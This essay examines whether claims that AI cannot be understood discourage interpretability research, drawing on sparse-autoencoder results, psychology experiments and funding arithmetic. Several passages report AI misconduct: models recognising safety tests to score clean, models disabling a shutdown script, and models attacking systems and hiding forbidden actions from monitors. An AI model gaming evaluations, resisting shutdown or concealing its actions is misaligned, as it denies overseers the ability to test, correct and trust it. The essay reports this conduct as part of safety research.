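Here each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern across many neurons, $f_i$ is how strongly that pattern is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards a close match to $a$ and discourages using many patterns at once, so for any one prompt nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers hope each pattern will stand for one concept that a person can name.

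At first the team tried to get a closer match with fewer patterns, and it succeeded. But nobody knew how close a match had to be to be useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Neel Nanda, says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. The team then began to ask what the technique could do.

One test was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that hadn't appeared in training. The team compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot a$, with the weights chosen to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. They expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on requests for poisons might learn to detect chemistry and miss a request for help with stalking, whereas a classifier built from a few readable concepts should detect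 the intent to harm in both. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders had done worse than the probes. The team gave fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority "for the moment".

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, also found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had no consistent advantage over simple methods. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they tried hard to find a good simple method to compare them with, and then the improvement disappeared. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

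These tests don't quite settle whether autoencoders find a model's real concepts. The autoencoder might have found them, and the team might have been wrong to expect a classifier built from readable concepts to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested the question more directly by using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. This can happen because an autoencoder can reconstruct data from mixtures of the true features without separating them.

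According to Premise 4, doubt causes effort to fall, but at DeepMind the doubt came after the work. People who wanted the technique to succeed tried it for about a year, got poor results, and therefore came to doubt it. One would want a research team to cut back after that, even if its verdict later turns out to be wrong.

Nanda then came to doubt the goal as well as the technique. After interviewing him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, the host, Wiblin, summarised his message as being that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead" and that Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. The words "probably" and "no path" make this a difficulty claim, though a severe one, about the most demanding kind of understanding.

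In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new approach, in which researchers pick a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, find a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored zero for misbehaviour on the company's existing safety tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The researchers did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the subtraction.

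Sometimes the team could explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Some models disabled a shutdown script after being told that they would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems. The team read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied.

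Google DeepMind gives several reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering is far off. One is superposition. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network may compensate when researchers switch one part off, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what that part did. Models also now reason in long chains and use outside tools, which makes the process researchers have to explain much more complicated. Finally, the mismatch between autoencoders and the models they approximate shows no sign of disappearing.

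But the team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment, and that it is "not claiming that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop". It mainly argues that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical tasks. The team also didn't drop autoencoders altogether. Nanda says they are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but poor at detecting or changing a concept researchers can already name.

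A practical task can mislead as well. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when the model thinks something like "I should lie now". The detector might get a perfect score on today's tests and still miss real deception. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for such failures. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly agrees with the new approach, objects that the team never explains how researchers would notice that a task had stopped measuring progress toward the goal. A deeper account of the model might help them notice.

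Whether effort fell therefore depends on which kind of understanding one counts. The team worked less on explaining all the internal workings of a model and more on tracing the causes of particular behaviour and changing that behaviour. It also urged researchers elsewhere to do the same, so its discouraging statement could have had a wider effect. The field lost something if people who would have made progress on full reverse-engineering moved because a respected team told them to, but nobody has measured how many did.

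### Anthropic's shorter horizon

A few weeks after DeepMind gave autoencoders lower priority, Dario Amodei urged other companies to put more into interpretability. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on it becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems by 2027. Amodei argued that because time might run out, more people should join the field, governments should require openness about safety practices, and there should be export controls on chips, which might buy a year or two. A warning that understanding may come too late therefore doesn't have to discourage people. Amodei also had an interest in being optimistic, since he hoped interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

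By the end of 2026, his company's interpretability team had moved in much the same direction as DeepMind's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models think at levels other than their smallest components.

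Lindsey's reasons are mostly about new demand for interpretability. Anthropic has relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These are value claims, and they make looking inside models more urgent. If anything, the team turned away from complete understanding because people needed partial understanding sooner.

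Meanwhile, work on the tools continued. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of sparse autoencoder, more than a year after DeepMind had turned away from basic research on them. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved "lens" for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The original lens measured how small changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later, and averaged this over many positions in the text. Some positions gave very noisy measurements, so the new version sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor measurements. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

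Some researchers are also still pursuing the most ambitious goal, recovering models' internal algorithms. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey, Atticus Geiger and David Bau among them. Doubt seems to have led researchers to move a good deal of effort from one kind of interpretability to another, but not to abandon any of the main kinds.

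### A belief that changed the method

A false belief can do harm by leading researchers to work on the wrong things, even if none of them give up. Nick Cammarata thinks this happened in his own field. Early researchers studied neurons and circuits directly, then turned to autoencoders because they came to believe in superposition.

The evidence for this belief was weaker than its influence suggests. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread out among unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later layers to read back. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons, that it was the only such circuit he had seen, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second one of the right kind. He also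 retrained the classifier with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in the original, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version.

If Cammarata is right, the field lost several years of work on networks' actual neurons because of a mistaken belief about how hard networks are to read. Superposition would also be a weaker reason for DeepMind's team to think full reverse-engineering is a remote prospect. The team's other reasons would still apply, as would inneratom-ai's objection to Cammarata's conclusion, which is that large language models have so many active neurons. What Cammarata describes in vision models may also not fully apply to language models.

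This is probably the best support in the recent dispute for a modified version of premise 4. The researchers thought they needed a particular tool to understand networks, and worked hard on it, but none of them thought that understanding networks was impossible. The revised belief has also attracted attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

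### Was it long thought impossible?

Amodei writes that for decades the accepted view was that understanding the inside of these models was "impossible". If he is right, the history of interpretability is a natural test of premise 4, because the field grew despite that view. Olah began a systematic interpretability programme at Google and continued it at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

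The remark needs some caution, though, because Amodei cites no survey or paper for it and says his history is coloured by what he saw at the companies where he worked. It also suits a company that has invested heavily in proving the conventional wisdom wrong. There is plenty of evidence that some people thought otherwise. In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published a survey of methods for extracting readable rules from trained networks. Potts points to work from 2013 in which Zeiler and Fergus studied which parts of an image affected a classifier's output, and used what they learned to build one of the best classifiers of the time. Some of those who stayed away from the field may have agreed with Zachary Lipton, who doubted in 2015 whether interpretation was worth the trouble.

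If Amodei is nevertheless right, the field's growth refutes the simplest form of premise 4, that a widespread belief in impossibility is enough to stop research. The belief could still discourage individuals. Olah presumably didn't share it, and a few dissenters are enough to start a new field. The field might have grown ten years earlier if more people had thought interpretability was possible. Or it may have had to wait for models that were interesting enough to study, in which case the conventional wisdom made little difference. The total number of researchers isn't enough to decide between these explanations, especially since AI research as a whole was expanding quickly. That would require evidence of what people believed before they chose what to work on.

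### The supposed price of readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that a different belief does harm, namely that a model people can read must be less accurate than one they can't. She calls this a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She says companies and researchers who accept it build opaque models and try to explain them afterwards, when they could have built readable models that worked as well.

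One of her examples is a 2018 competition for which the credit-scoring company FICO supplied data on people who had applied for loans secured on their homes. The competition was designed on the assumption that a black box was necessary, so entrants were to build one that predicted who would fail to repay, and then explain it. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), by Rudin and Joanna Radin, reports that Rudin's team found a readable model to be about as accurate as the black boxes, and submitted that instead.

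Another example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues produced a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicted new arrests about as well on data from Florida. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural networks in the pneumonia study in the 1990s, returned to that problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and it let doctors see the mistaken asthma pattern and remove it.

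Rudin's general reason for expecting this is that on many data sets, a large number of quite different models do almost equally well. When the set of good models is large, it is likely to include a simple one, though researchers will only find it if they look for it. This isn't a proof, and she doesn't present it as one, because for some problems the good models might all be complicated.

All three examples use tables, in which each column already means something, such as an applicant's age or number of missed payments. A single pixel or part of a word means very little by itself, so a model that works with them has to form its own concepts. Rudin's group has also built image classifiers that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But no one has built a readable model that can do what a large language model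 does. Google DeepMind sees some progress on models that are interpretable from the start, but "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for the most advanced systems.

It is also hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the belief, because the examples show that people built opaque models without needing to, but not why they did. Rudin herself points out that companies can profit from keeping a model secret, and that a readable model may take more computation and expert time to build. A lender with either motive would choose the black box even if it knew a simple model was just as accurate.

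Even so, Rudin compares what people built with what they could have built, and the dispute over mechanistic interpretability has no such comparison. In credit scoring and arrest prediction, anyone who accepts without checking that readable models are less accurate may give one up and gain nothing. Chatbot developers have no equally good readable model to overlook, so they have so far lost much less by holding the same belief.

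## What people do when they expect to fail

Nobody recorded what interpretability researchers believed before they chose what to work on, so we can't tell from the field's history how much expecting to fail reduces effort. Psychologists can test this in a laboratory by giving some subjects an impossible task and then measuring what all the subjects do next. Their experiments bear on premise 3, that people who think a goal is unattainable try less than people who think it is hard. The best-known series of these experiments began with dogs.

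### Shocks that some dogs could stop

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Maier strapped dogs into a cloth hammock and gave them 64 electric shocks over about an hour and a half. Eight of the dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads, and learned to. Eight "yoked" dogs got shocks that lasted just as long on average, but pressing the panel had no effect, and they typically stopped pressing it after about 30 shocks. Eight more dogs got no shocks at this stage.

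The next day, the researchers put each dog into a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could stop the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it started. In ten trials, the dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks failed to escape an average of 2.6 times, the dogs with no earlier shocks 2.3 times, and the yoked dogs 7.3 times. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed on at least nine trials, compared with one of the dogs with no earlier shocks and none of the dogs that had controlled theirs.

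The first two groups had received the same amount of shock, so pain alone couldn't explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did would stop a shock, and still expected this when they were in the box. Psychologists use the term learned helplessness for passivity that develops after uncontrollable events and persists when control becomes possible. Some yoked dogs happened to jump the barrier and end the shock, but even then they went back to enduring the shocks that followed.

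The groups were small, and the first group's results may look slightly better than they should because the researchers dropped two dogs that never learned to press the panel. A second experiment makes the interpretation more convincing. Nine dogs first had a session in the box in which they could escape, then inescapable shocks in the hammock, then more trials in the box. They escaped about as well as dogs that had never had inescapable shocks. While in the hammock, they also pressed the useless panel more than dogs that hadn't had the earlier escape session. The researchers later added nine dogs that couldn't stop the shocks by jumping during their first session in the box, and those dogs became as passive as dogs that had never been in the box before. The protection therefore came from having had control in the box rather than from being used to it. Seligman and Maier later called this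 protection immunization.

### Control as a difference between two probabilities

To say that someone has control over an outcome, one has to compare how likely the outcome is when they act with how likely it is when they don't. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, describe this as a difference:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act})$$

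Suppose a pedestrian presses the button at a crossing, and the light turns green within a minute 80 percent of the time. If it would have done so only 30 percent of the time without the press, pressing raises the probability by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the button is worth pressing. If it would have done so 80 percent of the time anyway, the difference is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and pressing has no effect. A pedestrian who always presses can't tell which kind of button it is, because the light usually turns green either way. In 1967, most psychologists thought animals learned only from what followed their actions. Seligman and Maier suggested, more radically, that dogs also take account of what happens when they do nothing.

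An outcome is uncontrollable for someone if nothing they could do would change its probability. Perceived control is how far people believe their own actions affect an outcome, so it depends on how probable they think the outcome is with and without those actions. A funder might think that ten more researchers would raise the chance of explaining some behaviour of an AI model from 2 percent to 7 percent. That is a difficulty claim, and the difference is 5 percentage points. Under an impossibility claim, both probabilities are zero, so adding researchers makes no difference.

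A person who believes that the AI companies will work out how their models think, whatever anyone else does, has as little reason to help as a person who believes that nobody ever will, because both expect their help to make no difference. The argument against calling AI impossible to understand covers only the second belief, but confident optimism could reduce effort in the same way.

### Students who could not stop a noise

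Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tested 96 students in four experiments, each with three groups of eight. In two experiments, the students first heard 45 bursts of a loud tone. One group could stop each burst by pressing a button four times, another had a button that did nothing, and a third just listened. In the other two, the students were first shown patterned cards and tried to work out which feature, such as the colour of a letter, the experimenter had chosen as correct. For one group there was no right answer. The experimenter called their choices correct or incorrect on a fixed schedule, then told them their final guess was wrong.

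Every student then did a second task, which was solvable. Some could stop a tone by sliding a knob from side to side. Others had 20 anagrams, all scrambled in the same way, so that anyone who saw how IARDT became TRIAD could solve the rest quickly.

In three of the four experiments, students who had no control over the first task did worse on the second than the other groups. The useless button made students worse at anagrams, and the insoluble card problems made them worse at stopping a tone. This suggests they had learned something more general than a habit of sitting still. In the other experiment, insoluble card problems had no significant effect on anagrams. Hiroto and Seligman repeated that experiment on new students, with four card problems instead of three, and the effect was significant. Three failures may have been too few, but an effect that appears only after researchers strengthen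 the treatment is less convincing than one they find on the first attempt.

Other details also make the study weaker evidence for premise 3 than its fame suggests. The students who had had no control did worse, but they didn't report trying any less than the others. They may have misjudged their own effort, or the earlier failure may have made them slower to learn without making them less willing to try. The experimenter had also told them they could do something to stop the tone, and they learned that they couldn't by trying and failing. Someone who hears that nobody can understand AI is in nearly the opposite position, because they are told it can't be done without having tried it themselves.

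Hiroto and Seligman also did not know whether the effect lasted once the students left the laboratory, since the students saw both tasks as parts of one experiment. Sometimes the effect doesn't appear even on the second task. In *Experimentally induced learned helplessness*, a study of how far the effect generalizes, people who had been through the uncontrollable phase became more anxious, depressed and hostile, but did no worse than the other participants on the next test.

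### The reason people give for failing

A student who can't stop a tone might decide that nobody could, or that other people could. Hiroto and Seligman asked students about both explanations. On a seven-point scale, students given unsolvable tasks gave each explanation an average score between 4.3 and 4.9, well above the scores from students given solvable ones. The original theory of helplessness treated the two beliefs as the same.

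*Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) distinguishes universal helplessness from personal helplessness. Its example of universal helplessness is a father who tries everything to save a child with leukaemia and concludes that neither he nor anyone else can do it. Its example of personal helplessness is a student who studies endlessly, fails anyway and decides that he is stupid. The psychologist Albert Bandura had drawn a similar distinction a year earlier. In Bandura's terms, the student has a low efficacy expectation because he doubts that he can carry out the right action, while the father has a low outcome expectation because he doubts that any action would work.

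In the revised theory, people who notice that their actions make no difference look for a reason, and that reason shapes what they expect next. People who blame a lasting cause expect to keep failing, and people who blame a cause that affects everything expect to fail at other tasks too. Blaming oneself also lowers self-esteem. Failure has these effects only if it leads people to expect more failure. This makes it more plausible that words alone could do harm, because an expert can lead people to expect failure, just as experience can.

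"Nobody can understand AI" is a statement of universal helplessness, and believing it can affect whether people want oversight. Most citizens know they can't read a neural network. If they think specialists can, they have good reason to want a regulator that employs some, but if they think nobody can, they have no one to give the job to.

But blaming the task can also protect people. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (1976) gave depressed and non-depressed students solvable problems, unsolvable problems or none, then tested them on anagrams. Failure made the non-depressed students worse at the anagrams. The depressed students also did badly, but they did much better when they blamed their failure on the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. The researchers concluded that failure causes helplessness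 only when it also makes people think less of their own ability.

The students did better when they thought that the problems had been very hard, which seems to count against premise 3. But their next task was anagrams, so they could start afresh even if they had decided that the card problems were unfair. A researcher who decides that neural networks are unreadable still has the same networks to study.

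In 1978, Frankel and Snyder gave students solvable or unsolvable problems, then described a set of anagrams as either moderately or highly difficult. Students who had failed did better when told the anagrams were highly difficult. If they had been helpless, the more discouraging description should have made them do worse. Huang (1985), in *An Investigation of the Effect of Ego-Threatening Instructions on Subsequent Task Performance*, got the same result with 80 students. Those who had failed took about 51 seconds per anagram on average when the experimenter called the anagrams moderately difficult, and about 34 seconds when he called them extremely difficult and added that he didn't really expect the students to do very well.

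Frankel and Snyder thought that the students were protecting their self-esteem. Failing again on a moderately difficult task would be embarrassing, so it was safer not to try and to blame the failure on lack of effort. The students would not need that excuse for failing at an extremely difficult task. In a 1981 follow-up, Snyder and colleagues gave students a different excuse by playing music they described as distracting, and performance again improved. Huang tested the explanation by telling half of the students that the tasks measured intelligence, which should have strengthened the effect. It made no difference, so the result looks more secure than the explanation. Huang suggested that students who have just failed may want to recover some pride, and that a very hard task offers more of it.

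*Learned helplessness and egotism (1989)* helps reconcile the two sides. The study led some students to blame themselves for failing at unsolvable problems, and others to blame outside causes. When the students moved on to new problems, the first group did worst if they had heard the problems were moderately difficult, as Frankel and Snyder would predict. The second group did worst if they had heard the problems were highly difficult, or if the problems were unimportant. People who think AI is impossible to understand mostly blame the machines, so they are more like the second group, whose performance does seem to drop after discouraging descriptions.

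These experimenters told students that the anagrams were "very hard" or "fairly hard", but never that they were impossible. Premise 3 is about the difference between "impossible" and "hard". The results mainly show that the effect of a discouraging description depends on what the listener has just been through and whom they blame for it.

### The theory turned round

Fifty years after the dog experiments, Seligman and Maier had come to think they had got the main point backwards. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) argue that prolonged adversity produces passivity by default, without it being learned, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

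The evidence comes mostly from male rats. One group can stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel, a second gets identical shocks but can't stop them, and a third gets none. A long series of shocks strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, which makes the rats fearful and less likely to escape later. If turning the wheel works, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. Rats didn't become passive after inescapable shocks if researchers had blocked the cells during the shocks. Activating the cells with drugs, without any shocks, made rats behave as if they had received inescapable ones.

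The new account explains why the effects of inescapable shock usually wear off after two or three days, a longstanding puzzle. This is odd if the animal has learned a general lesson about the world but makes sense if some of its brain cells are temporarily oversensitive. Five of the six worst-affected dogs in 1967 were still failing after a week, but they had had another session of shocks in the meantime. The account also explains immunization, because an animal that has learned to control one bad event responds differently to the next. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary, calls the reversal astonishing but doubts that the evidence is strong enough to rule out a role for learned passivity too.

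If the reversal is right, learned helplessness gives much weaker support to the argument about AI. In the original theory, people became passive because they believed nothing they did would help, and a newspaper article can spread that kind of belief. In the new theory, passivity comes from living through something bad for a long time, and reading that nobody understands chatbots is not that kind of experience.

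The new theory does suggest a different way in which impossibility claims might do harm. If people learn that they have control by exercising it, someone who is put off making a first attempt misses the early success that would have kept them going through later failures. Working out how a small network does clock arithmetic may have helped some researchers persist, much as a day of escapable shocks helped the immunized dogs. Nobody has tested this on researchers, though, and findings about the brainstems of rats may not apply to how people choose careers.

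The passive dogs are also a poor model for someone who decides not to work on a problem because an expert called it hopeless. Those dogs could end one shock by jumping and still not jump at the next. A person who bases a decision on information can usually change it when better information arrives. Premise 3 is about decisions like these, and it doesn't require anyone to be helpless.

### How much effort a task gets

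The psychologist Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory starts from the idea that people try not to waste effort. Gendolla (2025), in *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, reviews the theory and a large body of work based on it. Let $d$ be the effort that a task seems to require and $m$ the most effort that success would be worth. The effort $E$ that a person puts in is then roughly

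$$E = \begin{cases} d & \text{if success seems possible and } d \le m,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an engineer is investigating three faults in an AI model, and explaining each one is important enough to justify up to 8 units of effort. The faults need 3, 6 and 9 units to explain. The engineer will spend 3 units on the first and 6 on the second, but nothing on the third, even though they could have explained it. If the third fault starts driving customers away, and explaining it becomes important enough to justify 10 units, the engineer will spend the 9 it needs. But if the engineer believes a fault is impossible to explain, they will spend nothing on it, however important an explanation becomes.

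According to this rule, premise 3 is true only of goals that people think are worth the trouble. If a goal isn't important enough to them, they won't try, whether they hear that it is very hard or impossible. A researcher who says that understanding AI would be extraordinarily hard may therefore discourage some listeners just as much as one who says it is impossible. But when a task's difficulty is below the point at which people give up, calling it harder makes them work harder at it.

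Money, prizes or a sense of urgency can bring back someone who thought a task too hard to be worth it, but not someone who thinks it impossible. Dario Amodei has called for more people to join interpretability because time is short. His call could recruit people who think the work is too hard to be worth it, but it would give those who think it impossible no reason to start.

Researchers in this tradition measure effort through the heart, because people's own reports of how hard they tried are unreliable and their scores also depend on skill. When people try harder, the sympathetic nervous system makes the heart contract more forcefully. This shortens the pre-ejection period, the time between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the opening of the valve that lets the blood out, which is about a tenth of a second at rest. Many older studies used systolic blood pressure, which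 is easier to measure but also depends on how constricted the blood vessels are.

*Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task* (Framorando, Cai and colleagues, 2021) summarizes an experiment by Richter and colleagues in which effort, measured in this way, rose with the difficulty of the task and then dropped when it became extremely difficult. Gendolla reports another experiment in which success was obviously impossible, and people's blood pressure hardly responded. He counts more than 150 published studies that support the theory's basic predictions. He has worked within the theory for 25 years, so he isn't neutral, but its predictions are specific enough for an experiment to contradict them.

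People's opinion of their own ability affects how hard a task can get before they give up. Wright and Dill told some people that they had done badly on a first task and others that they had done well, then set them an easy or a hard target on a second. Those who thought they were good at it put more effort into the hard target, while those who thought they were bad at it put more into the easy one, presumably because the hard one looked out of reach. Mood had a similar effect in Gendolla's experiments. Sad people tried harder than happy people at easy tasks, which seemed to them to need more effort, but gave up sooner on difficult ones. Discouragement is therefore most harmful on tasks that are difficult but possible, and understanding AI is such a task if it is possible at all.

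Research differs from these tasks because nobody knows in advance how much effort it will take. According to the theory, when difficulty is unclear, importance directly determines how hard people try. In *Effect of Brain Stimulation on Effort Is Task Dependent*, Framorando, Delobel and Razzetto (2025) tested 41 young women on an easy task with a fixed target and on one where the women set their own pace and earned money for each correct answer. The researchers used weak electrical brain stimulation, which they expected to make rewards more attractive. It increased effort only on the second task, as the theory predicts. A scientist who doesn't know how hard neural networks are to explain may likewise work as hard as the problem seems to deserve. If that scientist is told the problem is insoluble, the difficulty is no longer unknown, and the theory predicts that they will stop trying.

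But many doubts about interpretability aren't that definite. The rule covers only whether success seems possible or impossible, so it's unclear how it applies to somebody who thinks a problem has a one in ten chance of being soluble. Most of the experiments also last about five minutes, so they measure how intensely people concentrate once they have sat down, and give little evidence about whether people would come back to the same problem every day for three years.

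### Students who would not give up

Coldren (2023), in *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, found that many students kept working on a problem without making progress. We would expect them to quit if people conserve effort so carefully. In five experiments, a total of 220 students saw pairs of geometric figures and tried to find out which feature the computer was rewarding. They could make up to 64 attempts at each problem and quit whenever they liked. In one problem, the computer marked half of the choices correct at random, so there was nothing to find.

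In the first three experiments, between 69 and 74 percent of the students used all 64 attempts on the unsolvable problem. That fell to 50 percent when Coldren cut the share of choices marked correct to a quarter, and to 46 percent when the students had only five minutes for three problems. Failing first seems to have done little lasting harm. In the third experiment, where the unsolvable problem came first, 71 percent of the students went on to solve the solvable one, compared with 85 and 82 percent in the earlier experiments, where the solvable problem came first.

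The result is strong evidence against the idea that failure quickly teaches people to give up. It is weaker evidence against premise 3, because Coldren didn't tell the students that any problem was unsolvable, and students expect test questions to have answers. They may have thought the problem was just hard. Pressing a key also takes little effort. In the first experiment, where the instructions asked for as many correct answers in a row as possible, 72 percent of students used every attempt on a problem they could already have solved, so people who persist aren't always hoping for a breakthrough.

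Coldren mentions an earlier experiment that provides the missing comparison, in which researchers warned students at the start that some of the problems would be impossible. Those students gave up on the unsolvable problems fairly early and made more attempts at the solvable ones. The warning changed what they did, as premise 3 implies, and it helped them. It was also true, and it applied to only some of the problems, so the students still had to work out which ones were impossible. A researcher who says that no short explanation can be exactly right about a very complex model gives colleagues a similar warning, while saying "Nobody can understand AI" is more like telling the students that every problem is unsolvable.

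### Hearing it from someone else

The argument about AI depends on what people do when somebody tells them that a goal is out of reach. *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (Hiroto, 1974) tested the effects of both experience and what people were told, using the same 96 students. Some first heard loud tones they couldn't stop, some heard tones they could stop, and some heard no tones. All then had 18 chances to stop a tone by sliding a knob. Hiroto told half of them that success depended on their skill, and the other half that he controlled the solution and that, for them, it was "a guessing game".

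The experimenter used a few sentences to shape what students believed about the task. Those who believed they were guessing acted early enough to prevent the tone 3.2 times on average, compared with 6.1 times for those who believed that skill mattered. But once the tone had started, they were no more likely to leave it running. By contrast, students who had been unable to stop the earlier tones let the tone run its course on more than half of the trials, compared with 13 and 11 percent in the other two groups, but they did not prevent significantly fewer tones.

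This is suggestive, because studying AI systems before they cause trouble is also a way to get ahead of a problem. But it is only one experiment about a noise, and even the students who were guessing had heard that there was something they could do. As with Wright and Dill's false feedback and the warning about impossible problems, the message also came from the person who had designed the task and could be expected to know. The public hears about AI from experts who contradict one another, and a listener who doubts the speaker has no reason to act differently.

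People also differ in how easily they are discouraged. Before the experiment, Hiroto had sorted the students by whether they generally thought outcomes depended on their own actions or on luck and other people. Among those with the useless button, students who believed in their own actions pressed it a median of 21 times, and those who believed in luck and other people pressed it 5.5 times. Scientists have usually solved many problems after first failing at them, so they may be more like the first group, and like the immunized dogs. If so, premise 3 may apply more weakly to established researchers than to students choosing a field or to citizens who have never tried to influence a technology company.

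Reasonably good evidence supports a narrow version of the idea that individuals try less when they expect to fail. People who are convinced that a task is impossible put little effort into it, but people who think it is hard will work at it if it matters enough to them. The evidence comes from short tasks, and little of it concerns people who believed a task was impossible only because someone told them so.

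We can be less sure that the same rule applies to a laboratory, a foundation or a government. An engineer who stops working on a hopeless fault either does less work or moves on to another task, but when a foundation turns down a hopeless project, the money usually goes to somebody else's project, which may be a better one. People within an organization also disagree. If nine members of a research group think a problem is insoluble and the tenth doesn't, the group may still solve it, so a belief that would make one person give up might only slow an institution down.

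An institution can also give one person's belief more influence. If the official in charge of a grant programme thinks a problem is insoluble, twenty researchers who disagree may have to work on something else. Their motivation would be intact, so an experiment on individual effort would miss this effect.

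## How the expected odds of success affect research funding

The students in the helplessness experiments had little to gain from solving an anagram. A funder usually has more at stake, and it can make sense to pay for research that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. Whether a pessimistic funder pays for the research therefore depends partly on how sure they are that it will fail.

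### How sure a funder has to be

Suppose a programme to explain how large AI models work would cost $50 million, and success would be worth $10 billion to the world (both figures are invented). The expected return is the probability of success times $10 billion, so the programme breaks even at a probability of 0.5 percent.

Now suppose that the funder is 90 percent sure the goal is impossible, and gives the programme a 20 percent chance if it turns out to be possible after all. The overall chance of success is

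$$(1 - 0.9) \times 0.2 = 0.02.$$

If a programme costs $50 million and success would be worth $10 billion, a 2 percent chance of success gives an expected return of $200 million, four times the cost. The expected return falls below the cost only if the funder is more than 99.5 percent sure that success is impossible. A funder who is completely sure expects no return, however much success would be worth.

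This gives experts a good reason to choose their words carefully. If an expert who is 95 percent sure that a project will fail tells the funder that success is "impossible", the funder will estimate the expected return at zero instead of $100 million.

The calculation can also justify funding too many projects. Anyone can promise benefits worth $10 billion, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.5 percent chance of success from a 0.05 percent one. A funder that paid for every such promise would soon run out of money, so it may be sensible to turn down projects that look very unlikely to succeed, even when their expected benefits exceed their cost. Funding also achieves very little if AI companies would explain their models without it.

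Research rarely succeeds or fails completely. A funder who is certain that nobody will ever fully explain a large model might still pay $50 million for a reliable way to find out why it gave particular answers.

Most funders also have to choose between projects. Suppose a second programme, which would test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave, also costs $50 million and has a 5 percent chance of producing the same $10 billion benefit. Its expected return is $500 million. A funder with only $50 million to spend should choose the testing programme if it is more than 75 percent sure that interpretability is impossible. Interpretability then gets nothing, but total research spending stays the same.

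When doubt redirects money in this way, exaggerated doubt loses less than the full value of the cancelled programme. If the funder should have given interpretability a 50 percent chance of success, its expected return was $1 billion. The testing programme's expected return is $500 million, so choosing it loses only half of the $1 billion.

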